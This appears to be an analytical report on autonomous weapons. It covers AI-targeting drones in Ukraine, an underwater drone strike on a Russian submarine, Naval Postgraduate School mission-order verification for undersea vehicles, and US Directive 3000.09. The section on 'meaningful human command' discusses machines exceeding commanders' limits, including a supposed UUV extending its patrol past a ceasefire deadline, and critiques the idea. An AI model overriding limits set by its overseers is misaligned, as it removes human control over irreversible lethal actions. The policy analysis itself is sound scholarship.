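A Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described an experiment near Bakhmut to New Scientist. According to Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, which summarises that article, the drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets, analysed them and attacked. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Kokhanovskyi's account is plausible, but the wreckage could have had other causes. The date is unclear, because Syzov places the test about two years before June 2026 but also during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that took place in 2023. Syzov also reports that Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

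The other claim concerns a small winged Russian drone that crashed into a wall on 6 July 2026 on its way to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and those from several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software inside the drone.

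This is the best physical evidence so far that either side has let software choose targets, though it still requires some inference. Readable code can reveal which objects a drone could recognise, but the same kind of code could draw squares around objects on a pilot's screen and wait for approval. A stored record of the flight, or a drone with no receiver for a pilot's orders, would be stronger evidence. The investigators work for a country at war with Russia, but they compared several wrecks, which makes it less likely that they misread a single unusual drone. The account suggests that the software picked the petrol station and that the three people died because the drone missed it.

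*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue to their targets after losing contact. But it attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the further claim that some can search for and select targets themselves. Both levels of confidence seem right.

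### From locking on to choosing

Jamming pushes designers towards drones that choose their own targets, because the link can fail before the drone is close enough to lock on to a target the pilot has picked. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its software can lock on to a truck from 1 kilometre away. If the link fails in the last kilometre, the pilot has already marked the truck and the software only has to follow it for at most 36 seconds. If the link fails 5 kilometres out, the drone must fly for nearly two and a half minutes before it can lock on, and by then a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour will have travelled 1.6 kilometres.

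The pilot may have chosen a truck from another drone's video, but the attacking drone has to find it again. If there are three trucks on the road, the software has to select the one that matches or accept any of them. Designers who keep extending the time a drone can work without its pilot will end up with a weapon that chooses its own targets, even if they never set out to build one, unless they program it to abandon the attack when it can't find the original target.

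Better lock-on delays this point. The CSIS report puts the average range for recognising targets in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, with up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Both armies have also turned to drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight and limits the drone's range to the length of the cable. So jamming does not make autonomous choice inevitable, though it makes that option attractive for drones that have to fly further than a fibre can reach.

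The main restraint is that the software might attack the wrong thing. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use Soviet-designed vehicles and have captured many from each other, so recognising a type of tank doesn't establish whose it is. A commander could confine the search to ground behind the enemy's front line, but civilians live in some of that territory. Bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets also cause problems for the software, according to the CSIS report. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models will run on cheap chips, and have to keep retraining them as Russian tactics change.

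Supporters of autonomous search answer part of this by pointing out that in some places along the front, civilians have left and almost everything that moves belongs to an army. A drone confined to such a strip might rarely attack civilians. Human pilots also make mistakes when their video feed breaks up. The argument is fair for those places, provided that somebody checks that the strip is empty of civilians and keeps checking as people return for their belongings or flee across it.

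Law and policy place only limited restraint on designers. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so its practice of leaving the decision to people depended on what commanders wanted and what the technology could do. Governments at the United Nations are still discussing proposals to restrict such weapons. Commanders may also see little need for drones to choose their own targets while locking onto a target chosen by a person brings most of the benefit. That could change if jammers reach further, and, as with the uncrewed jets, letting the drones choose might take only new software.

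### Sub Sea Baby at Novorossiysk

A drone loses contact with its operator under water even without jamming. Ukraine's best-known underwater drone attack took place in December 2025 at Novorossiysk, a Russian naval base on the Black Sea.

On 15 December the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) announced that Sub Sea Baby drones had blown up a Kilo-class submarine in the port. It said the submarine had suffered critical damage and "was effectively put out of action". British military intelligence thought the vessel was highly likely the B-271 Kolpino, according to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 20 December 2025* (2025). The Russian defence ministry acknowledged an attack but said that "not a single ship or submarine" had been damaged, according to a statement quoted in TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025).

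The explosion is beyond reasonable doubt. The SSU released a video of it, and satellite images show that it destroyed part of the pier near the submarine's stern. The drone is not visible in the video, so the SSU is the only source for its name and type. An underwater approach would explain why it cannot be seen.

The damage to the submarine is harder to establish. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) described the images as supporting the Russian account but far from conclusive. TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) reported estimates that the blast was less than 20 metres from the visible part of the stern, and noted that satellites can't photograph damage below the waterline. Even if the drone hit the pier, it may have damaged the submarine, because water carries the shock of an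 explosion well. Russia published a video of an apparently intact submarine, but it didn't show the stern.

Later evidence supports Ukraine's account. British intelligence judged on 20 December that the submarine was probably unable to sail. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Sub Hit by Ukraine Undersea Drone Is Stationary, Leaking Oil* describes photographs of a leak, probably of diesel fuel. By 19 January the submarine had not moved for 35 days, although other vessels had left or changed berths, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show Russian sub still hasn’t moved* (2026). The submarine could have stayed in port for other reasons, but a navy dispersing its ships to protect them would probably have moved this one if it could. The attack therefore probably did serious damage, though nobody outside Russia can say how much.

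There is less evidence about how the drone navigated. It had to pass through the harbour entrance and then turn sharply back towards the submarine, which the naval analyst H I Sutton called "extremely challenging navigation" in NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine*. Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with 'Sub Sea Baby' drone* suggests that the drone probably followed preset points before its own systems steered it to the target. The article presents this as a guess and notes that operators might have been able to guide the drone in real time.

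Ukraine seems to have had a view of the harbour, because the SSU's video apparently came from an onshore camera inside the base. Green boxes on the images label the warships, so software may have helped to identify them. To steer the drone, an operator would also have needed a link to it, perhaps through an antenna above the surface, and there is no public evidence that it had one.

The human role in this attack is easier to infer than how the drone navigated, because the target was a stationary submarine at a pier and Ukraine had evidently prepared with care. The SSU later said in *New details of unique special operation* that it had first destroyed the only Russian aircraft of its type in the Black Sea able to detect the drone. People therefore almost certainly chose the submarine before the drone left. If so, the software only had to get the drone to a location, and Novorossiysk is an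 example of release on command with the order given in advance. The attack is therefore little evidence of whether an underwater drone can recognise a ship.

If the submarine had sailed during the approach and another vessel had taken its berth, a drone heading for fixed coordinates would have exploded beside the wrong ship. Without a link to the drone, nobody watching the harbour camera could have stopped it.

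TurDef's *Ukraine Hits Russian Kilo-class Submarine with Kamikaze UUV* raises the possibility that Sub Sea Baby is a new name for Marichka, an older drone that Ukraine had already shown in a test video, but TWZ found the relationship unclear. Ukraine has also developed a drone called Toloka. Marichka is about 6 metres long, with a reported range of 620 miles, according to *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*. Observers have speculated that it finds enemy vessels automatically and explodes when a human sends a command. A person would then make the final decision, but only if the command could reach the drone beside its target in an enemy harbour.

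Russia evidently expects more such attacks. In July 2026 its defence ministry claimed to have hit a floating dock near Odesa that stored and launched autonomous underwater vehicles, according to *В порту Черноморска поражены коллекторное судно и плавучий док для спуска ПА* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT. If Russian ships respond by spending more time at sea, coordinates will no longer be enough to target them. A drone would have to find a moving ship and distinguish it from nearby ships, using whatever description its operators had loaded before launch.

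## Setting the limits before departure: the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders

When operators can't reach a submerged vehicle, they can control it only through the orders they gave it before it left. The US Naval Postgraduate School has spent years working out how to write such orders. Its Ethical Control project published its main report in August 2020, after a year of research funded by the arms maker Raytheon. Brutzman and colleagues reduced the project's subject, human supervision of uncrewed undersea systems, to one question: "Can qualified robots correctly follow human orders?"

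Their answer is yes, if people write the orders precisely enough for a computer to check. Human crews mostly avoid ethical dilemmas by following orders that already comply with the law of war. The researchers want to give uncrewed vehicles the same kind of orders, with a human responsible for the result, rather than try to give the vehicles moral judgement.

### How the orders work

The school's researchers first tried a more ambitious program, meant to reason as a submarine's commander would. It worked well on Phoenix, an underwater vehicle they tested at sea in the mid-1990s, but they concluded that there is no general way to prove that such a program will carry out a given mission correctly. For Aries, the next vehicle, they used a fixed set of tasks and fixed rules for moving between them, so they could check that every possible outcome led where they intended.

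Neither vehicle had ethical limits in its software. When the researchers set out to add some in the early 2010s, they found that each task needed a third outcome besides success and failure. They called it an exception, and it covers cases where the vehicle could continue the task only by breaking a rule.

Planners using the method divide a mission into goals, such as searching an area or following a ship. For each goal, they specify what the vehicle should do after success, failure or an exception. After finding a ship, the vehicle might identify it, and after an engine fault, it might return home. If the ship is about to enter neutral waters, the vehicle might treat this as an exception and wait for instructions.

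Planners then add constraints, such as safe zones, periods when an attack is allowed, and points where the vehicle needs human permission. They also specify when each task must end, for example at a time limit or when the battery runs low, because otherwise a vehicle could repeat a search forever.

The Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders use a format called Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, whose fixed vocabulary is close to ordinary naval terms. Officers can read the orders or view them as a flow chart, and programs can translate them for different kinds of vehicle. This reduces the risk that a programmer builds a different mission from the one an officer approved.

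A computer checks the orders for errors of form, such as a missing value. It then breaks them into simple statements about which task follows which and applies logical rules to find contradictions. Finally, planners run the mission in a simulator, fix what goes wrong and check it again.

Simple orders can be checked thoroughly. A mission of eight tasks, each done once with three possible outcomes, has at most 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, and a computer can try them all.

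### Four missions in simulation

The researchers applied the method to four missions. In one, a vehicle finds a sailor who has fallen overboard and stays nearby until rescuers arrive. In another, a vehicle tracks a lifeboat beyond the horizon, where contact with the ship may be intermittent. In a third, a vehicle pursues and warns pirates who are attacking a merchant ship, but a human must confirm who they are and order any lethal force.

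In the hardest mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's signals. A vehicle that simply reacts to the signals attacks the ship, which would be a war crime. Better orders require the vehicle to compare the signals with other information and get human permission before attacking. Without permission, it reports the signals and looks for the real enemy.

Brutzman and colleagues wrote all four missions in the new format and converted them for logical checking. The rescue was the most developed, and they had stepped through a simulated eight-phase version of it in two programming languages. In the report's summary, they conclude that people can now keep ethical control over long distances and periods of time, but in a later chapter they acknowledge that the method still needs demonstrations for all the missions.

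The hospital ship comparison is weak evidence because the researchers wrote its outcome into the orders. The cautious vehicle holds fire because nobody gives permission, but a real operator who received the same false signals might have given it. All four missions also take place at the surface, although the project was about undersea systems. The researchers chose them as public substitutes for classified missions, so they may have studied closer examples that outsiders can't see.

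### What a logical check can prove

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain more explicitly, in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, that the check can prove that no route through the orders breaks a constraint and that at least one might achieve the mission's goals. But the proof relies on a list of the vehicle's abilities, including which constraints the vehicle can tell it is about to break. If an engineer has listed "can recognise a hospital ship", the checker treats that as true. The proof therefore doesn't cover the errors in sonar recognition discussed earlier, which are probably the greater danger. In Naval Postgraduate School slides from 2020, the researchers answered a question about current limitations partly by saying that the method supports operations where identification is "tractable".

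The logical language they used also allows for the possibility that some facts are missing, which can hide mistakes. If a rule requires a permission step before every attack and the planners forget to include one, the checker may infer that the step exists but was left unstated, instead of reporting an error. The researchers were exploring a different tool to avoid such results.

The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, publishes the queries that the checker runs on each mission. These list the goals and branches, find the starting goal, and find goals that lead back to themselves. They do not yet check whether a mission contains all the ethical constraints it needs, which the researchers leave to future queries. That check would be the most useful one for a navy, since planners are more likely to leave out a limit than to write two that contradict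 each other.

The researchers have since improved the testing. In December 2020 a collaborator, Jon Cefalu, demonstrated a program that tries every variation of a mission and detects endless loops. A 2021 project by Brutzman and colleagues dealt with collecting data from uncrewed systems so that others could repeat the evaluations. The researchers also want the navy to qualify vehicles for particular missions, much as it qualifies sailors. The highest level would cover lethal missions against a deceptive enemy.

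They recommended in 2020 that the navy build Ethical Control into its shared software for uncrewed vessels, but it doesn't seem to have become a common standard. In *Developing a Framework for Unmanned Autonomous Vehicle Collaborative Autonomy*, a thesis at the same school, Callahan (2025) found that the navy still had no unifying architecture for managing missions with several vehicles. One of Callahan's advisers, Duane Davis, had helped develop the three-outcome logic. In another of the school's reports, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) approach the subject through programme management and systems engineering. The project does not appear to have published an account of a sea trial in which an armed vehicle followed such orders.

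### A twelve-hour patrol

For a hypothetical patrol, such orders might send a UUV to a strait and allow it to attack one class of enemy frigate between 06:00 and 18:00. They would require the UUV to surface and ask for permission before attacking, if it can, and to hold fire if it gets no permission.

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | Start searching | Engine fault: go home | Neutral waters ahead: turn back and wait |
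| Find a frigate of the class | Ask for permission | None found by 18:00: go home | Area boundary ahead: turn back and keep searching |
| Get permission | Attack | Refusal, or no answer within 20 minutes: resume the search | Civilian ship close to the target: wait |
| Attack | Go home | Launcher fault: go home | Permission expired, or target outside the area: hold fire and resume the search |

Suppose a UUV is operating under level 3 control and its software matches a contact to the class at 15:40. The UUV raises its antenna at 15:50 and sends a compressed sonar picture, because a full recording could take hours to send over an acoustic link. At 15:58 an operator gives permission that lasts 20 minutes. If the UUV reaches a firing position at 16:10 and the path is clear, it launches. If it arrives at 16:20, the permission has expired and it must request it again.

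Even these orders leave gaps. A torpedo launched at 17:58 might hit at 18:04, so planners have to specify whether the deadline applies to the launch or the hit. Both sides may also have ships of the same class. Britain and Argentina both had Type 42 destroyers in the 1982 Falklands War, so an Argentine order to attack that class could have led to the loss of an Argentine ship.

Planners could make firing the default by changing one entry in the table. If no answer came within 20 minutes, the UUV would then attack instead of resuming its search. The new orders would be just as coherent, and the checker would accept them unless somebody had included a constraint requiring permission for every attack. Brutzman and colleagues want human authorisation for lethal force, but they allow people to give it either at the time or in advance. Their method can therefore enforce a rule to hold fire, but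 it doesn't require a navy to adopt one.

With firing as the default, the UUV operates at level 4 while it is in contact and at level 5 when nobody can receive its request. The words "if it can" also become much more dangerous, because a broken antenna, which would prevent an attack if the default were to hold fire, now removes the human from the decision. Software that overestimates the risk of surfacing has the same effect.

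The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that over many patrols the software finds 100 ships that appear to meet the conditions, of which 90 are proper targets and 10 are not. The UUV reaches an operator in half the cases, for 45 of the proper targets and 5 of the other ships. The operator approves all 45 proper targets and rejects 3 of the 5 other ships.

| | Proper targets attacked | Wrong ships attacked |
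|---|---|---|
| Hold fire without permission | 45 | 2 |
| Fire if there is no answer | 90 | 7 |
| Hold fire, enemy blocks every message | 0 | 0 |
| Fire if there is no answer, enemy blocks every message | 90 | 10 |

Firing by default doubles the number of useful attacks but more than triples the number of wrongful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the targets would otherwise do and who is aboard the ships wrongly attacked. Stopping five frigates on their way to shell a city matters much more than stopping five on a routine patrol, and hitting a ferry is much worse than hitting an empty barge.

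### The military case for autonomous release

The strongest military argument for autonomous release is in the table's last two rows. If UUVs can never fire without permission, an enemy could stop them from attacking by blocking their messages, as with uncrewed jets, and this may be much easier than finding them. Blocking messages would not stop a UUV that can fire while out of contact, and an enemy that knows this might keep its ships in port.

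Some chances to attack are also too short for an exchange of messages. Suppose a ship passes 5 kilometres from a UUV at 20 knots, and the UUV's torpedo can reach 7 kilometres. The ship is within reach for about 16 minutes. If the UUV needs 20 minutes to come up, get an answer and return to a firing position, the ship escapes. The UUV is too slow to follow, and the ship may be carrying the troops that the patrol was supposed to stop.

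Asking may also reveal the UUV's position just as an armed enemy approaches. The enemy may then destroy it, along with any chance of a later attack and any information it has collected.

Keeping people close enough for a fast link would also put them in danger, and a large crewed submarine carries more than a hundred people. A navy that can close a strait with uncrewed vehicles has a strong moral reason not to send that submarine, but requiring human permission to release weapons might force it to.

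Supervision also takes people, and Landreth and Pfau think that having humans in the loop for every vehicle would needlessly limit how many UUVs a submarine could use, although they keep closer human control for attacks. Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who teaches at the US Naval War College, goes further. According to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*, he argues that in wartime, uncrewed systems will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input.

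Supporters can add that navies have always let submarines attack while out of contact. A captain leaves port with written orders, may hear nothing for days, and doesn't need approval from shore for each torpedo. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American air power think tank, likewise treats autonomy in weapons as a long-established practice that existing law can govern. On this view, a UUV with narrow orders is a cautious extension of what submarines already do.

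These arguments would probably persuade a navy fighting for its country's survival. They are much weaker in a limited war or a crisis, where sinking the wrong frigate could do far more harm than letting one pass. The comparison with crewed submarines also leaves out the captain, who can look through a periscope and notice something the orders didn't cover.

### Facts that change after departure

Events after departure can make a UUV's orders wrong even when the vehicle is working correctly. Governments may agree a ceasefire at noon, a navy may hand a captured frigate to a neutral country, or a warship may start carrying civilians out of a besieged port. The UUV in the example would still find a ship of the specified class in the specified area before 18:00.

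Surrender is an especially hard case because the law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, but they may show it in ways that sonar can't detect. In August 1941, the crew of the German submarine U-570 surrendered to a British aircraft by showing a white flag. Planners could program a UUV to look for white flags, but it would need to raise a camera above the water, and another crew might instead signal with a lamp or stop their engines and get into lifeboats.

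Planners can argue that they don't need to foresee every event if they keep patrols short and orders narrow. A ceasefire is less likely to begin during a 12-hour patrol than a 30-day one. Planners can also rule out attacks on ships that have stopped, which would protect many crews that surrender, and keep the patrol away from ports from which civilians might flee. The orders can end the UUV's authority to fire if it misses a scheduled message. Each of these measures helps, but also removes some of the military advantage.

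Another reply is that people with a working communications link also act on old information. In May 1982 the British submarine HMS Conqueror followed the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano for about a day before ministers in Britain allowed an attack. By then the cruiser had turned away from the British fleet, but the ministers didn't know this. The attack killed 323 people. Many in Britain still considered the cruiser a threat, so better information might not have changed the decision.

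The example supports both sides. It shows that people can approve an attack based on outdated information. But Conqueror waited for permission without losing its target, so chances to attack are not always as brief as advocates of autonomous release assume. A slow UUV couldn't have kept up with the cruiser, which suggests that navies could reduce the need for autonomous release by building faster vehicles or longer-range torpedoes.

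### Sinking the wrong submarine

The worst mistake underwater might be to sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, thinking it was an ordinary attack submarine. Countries hide their missile submarines so that some could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. A government that lost one during a conventional war might conclude that its enemy had started to destroy its nuclear forces. It might then feel pressure to use its remaining missiles before losing them too.

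Software would have trouble preventing this, because missile submarines are designed to be quiet and navies have few recordings of each other's. The UUV's government might also be unable to explain what had happened. If a crewed submarine sinks the wrong vessel, its captain can report the attack and the reasons for it. If a UUV stays silent for another week, its government won't know whether it fired at all, even while the other side is demanding an answer.

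During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an encounter with a submarine came close to causing a nuclear disaster without any autonomous weapons. American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the crew apparently never received the explanation. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, argued against it.

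People ended the danger aboard B-59 by disagreeing about what was happening, and a UUV that fires by default would have no second officer to disagree. Defenders of autonomous release can fairly say that humans also created that danger. They can add that the risk doesn't depend on who or what fires, since the US Navy openly planned in the 1980s to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a conventional war.

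The simplest precaution is to forbid UUVs from attacking submarines without human permission. This conflicts with the lesson of the CAPTOR mine, which was to attack only submerged targets. That limit best protects ferries and freighters, but it directs the weapon at the vessels whose loss is most likely to start a nuclear war. Planners could restrict attacks on submarines to areas where no missile submarine would go, but the enemy keeps its missile submarines' patrol areas secret.

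Requiring human permission would not solve the problem either, because the operator would hear the same faint sounds. But the operator might know other things, such as where intelligence officers think the missile submarines are, or that the two governments have begun talks. Permission is useful here mainly because the person giving it can consider the politics of the war.

### Responsibility for the orders

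Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems that people use to offload it. Wood argues that the first kind can remain under meaningful human control even without supervision, though many critics of autonomous weapons think that a human has no real control over a weapon that runs unsupervised. The example patrol fits Wood's distinction fairly well, because a commander who names a class, an area and a period has chosen most of what will happen, while one who tells a UUV to "deal with any threat" has left the choice to the software.

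*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) describes how commanders might take responsibility for such choices. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign advance directives about the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before a mission, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, and rehearse the mission in simulation. For a slow undersea patrol, they would speed up the simulation so that people could concentrate on the moments that mattered. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" setting out the permitted missions, the limits, who is responsible for what, and which records the vehicle must keep.

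Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Advance directives have helped some patients, but researchers have often found no link between them and the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to functions they understand well, and that it will not deviate from its directive. That is reassuring when the directive is right, but a person could change their mind and spare a ship that had surrendered.

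A patient's directive carries less weight if doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt applies the same test to a commander's signature. An officer who signs without knowing how often the software mistakes a freighter for a frigate hasn't made an informed decision.

Hepworth and colleagues used Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" in 2026 with a different emphasis. Devitt's commander approves a detailed set of actions, but theirs lets the machine work out how to achieve the mission's purpose. They think this assigns responsibility better than a rule about the last human action before an attack. The operator who clicks "approve" may have had 15 seconds and a label on a screen, whereas the commander may have had days to plan the mission.

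That is an advantage, because a navy that judged control only by the final click could blame a junior operator for a mission that senior officers had planned badly. But the operator knows something about the present situation that the commander could not have learned in days of planning.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches hospital.

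Hepworth and colleagues see the vehicle as acting like a good subordinate, because it exceeded a limit to serve the purpose behind it. This seems right for the ambulance, since waiting beside a tree could have killed the soldier. The same reasoning could be disastrous in the UUV. If the purpose was to stop enemy frigates and one appeared at 18:10, the software might extend the patrol by ten minutes, even though the commander had chosen 18:00 because a ceasefire was due to start then. Seeking approval after the launch would be too late, because the torpedo couldn't be recalled.

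The two approaches can be combined if commanders distinguish flexible limits from absolute ones. Brutzman and colleagues also want people to command machines through missions, but in their method a vehicle that reaches a constraint follows the exception that planners wrote for it. A commander could give a UUV a good subordinate's freedom to choose its route, speed and search pattern, and even to arrive late, while setting absolute limits on the use of its weapon, including the area, the deadline and the need for permission.

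## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

A computer can enforce a rule against firing without permission, but people must decide whether to include that rule in a UUV's orders. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US military policy on such decisions. It sets standards for designing and testing autonomous weapons without banning them, and requires senior officials to approve some of them before the military develops or uses them.

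The US Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The original was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to an article in War on the Rocks whose author worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it. People misread the original in opposite ways. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited them. Believing that the directive bans these weapons is still a common mistake, as an article in Lawfare points out. When the revision came out, Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the head of the office responsible, saying it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

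### Human judgment and testing

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. A commander who sets a UUV's area, deadline and permitted targets before launch is exercising some judgment over the use of force, and an official could decide that this is enough.

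The testing requirements are more specific. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. It must test the weapon again after any software changes. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. However, the directive leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to officials, so it doesn't settle whether a navy would need 299 successful firings or 30.

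A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A torpedo launched just before a patrol's deadline and due to hit just after it would probably break this rule, unless the commander meant the deadline to apply only to the launch.

### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need two approvals. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before the weapon enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that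 are not targets, and has passed a legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review if they have no autonomous mode. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. The exemption also covers certain systems that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and can stop them.

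Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. It is not expressly limited to sudden or massed attacks. The department's general definition of materiel does not exclude equipment with people aboard, so on an aggressive reading, a supervised UUV whose design never had a senior review could sink a frigate that was hunting it. But the exemption applies only if an operator can intervene, so it does not cover a UUV that is out of contact.

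The directive restricts trials less than weapons in service. The first approval is due only at formal development, after engineers have completed a preliminary design. The second is for operational use, which the directive distinguishes from "testing, exercises, or experiments". The US Navy could therefore conduct range tests of a UUV that chooses its own target before either approval is due, though the general rules on human judgment and testing would still apply.

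In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The requirement for human judgment and the duty to follow the law of war still apply under a waiver. The department publishes no regular count of waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a provision on notifying Congress of waivers.

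### What happens when the link fails

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 text has no such rule.

The directive instead requires any weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's limits to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A UUV without a link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. But the rule depends on the limits of the engagement, so if a UUV has authority to attack a class of ship until 18:00 and finds one at 15:40, losing contact doesn't by itself oblige it to hold fire.

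The directive also lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version did too. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the 2023 text adds that minimising them does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". A designer could therefore argue that firing while out of contact is acceptable if the risk of hitting the wrong ship is low enough.

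Dropping the old rule probably changed less than it might seem. A jet that starts choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires a senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. But the old rule also specified what engineers had to prevent a vehicle from doing, even by accident, when its link broke. The current exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how people intend them to work, so only the general testing requirements guard against a jet that starts choosing targets because of a software fault.

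### Mines

The directive excludes mines from its scope. GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a catalogue entry that lists the 2012, 2017 and 2023 versions, shows the same exclusion in earlier wording. It does not define a mine or explain why mines are excluded.

A torpedo mine such as CAPTOR or Hammerhead needs no senior review under the directive, although it selects its own target. It still needs a legal review under other department rules. If Orca lays Hammerheads, the directive might require no senior approval for either the submarine or the mine.

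The exclusion for mines depends heavily on what the Navy calls the weapon. If its lawyers decided that Hammerhead was not a mine, it would be a guided weapon capable of selecting its own target, which the directive explicitly covers. The Navy might also be tempted to call a UUV that rests on the seabed a mine. That label would be a stretch for a vehicle that can return home, but more plausible for a mine that moves a few hundred metres every week.

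The directive also excludes weapons that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. That exclusion would not cover a Mk 48 that Excalibur's software steered through a wire, because no operator would be guiding it.

### Applying the directive to three designs

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous usually depends on whether the operator has selected a particular group of targets or only a type of target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla. Under the directive, a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, is not such a group. The table applies this distinction to a jet, a UUV and a torpedo mine, and to a variant of each of the first two.

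| Design | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Jet that fires at a target its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same jet, with a mode for attacking any hostile fighter in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| UUV sent to attack two frigates that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| UUV allowed to attack any vessel of a set class | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Torpedo mine | Excluded | No |

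The directive's treatment of an uncrewed jet depends on whether an operator chooses the target. If one does, the jet's software may track aircraft, recommend targets and choose when to fire, and its missile may home by itself. The US Air Force's promise that humans will order every weapon release by its uncrewed jets is therefore stricter than the directive, which would let the Air Force seek approval for an autonomous mode.

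The rule covers a case that the Naval Postgraduate School's checker does not. Changing the UUV's mission orders so that it fired when nobody answered would turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, which a commander could not use without the senior officials' approval or a waiver.

The directive works less well for the two selected frigates. It requires senior review for a vehicle sent to find any ship of their class but not for one sent to find these two, even though finding two particular ships after days at sea is harder for software. Giving priority to the human choice is reasonable, but an operator's choice protects other ships only if the vehicle can recognise the ships the operator chose.

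Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives a similar example on land. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for tanks one by one, since a given tank can only be presumed to have belonged to the original formation. Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly an operator must define a group. A time limit would help, because the longer a vehicle is out of contact, the less an order to attack "those two frigates" differs from an order to attack any similar ship.

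### Whether "appropriate" constrains anything

Critics think the word "appropriate" is too vague to restrain a military that wants an autonomous weapon. Tan notes that the word has no agreed definition and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the revised directive responds inadequately to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which worked with Human Rights Watch on that review, warned that the directive could make it easier to develop these weapons.

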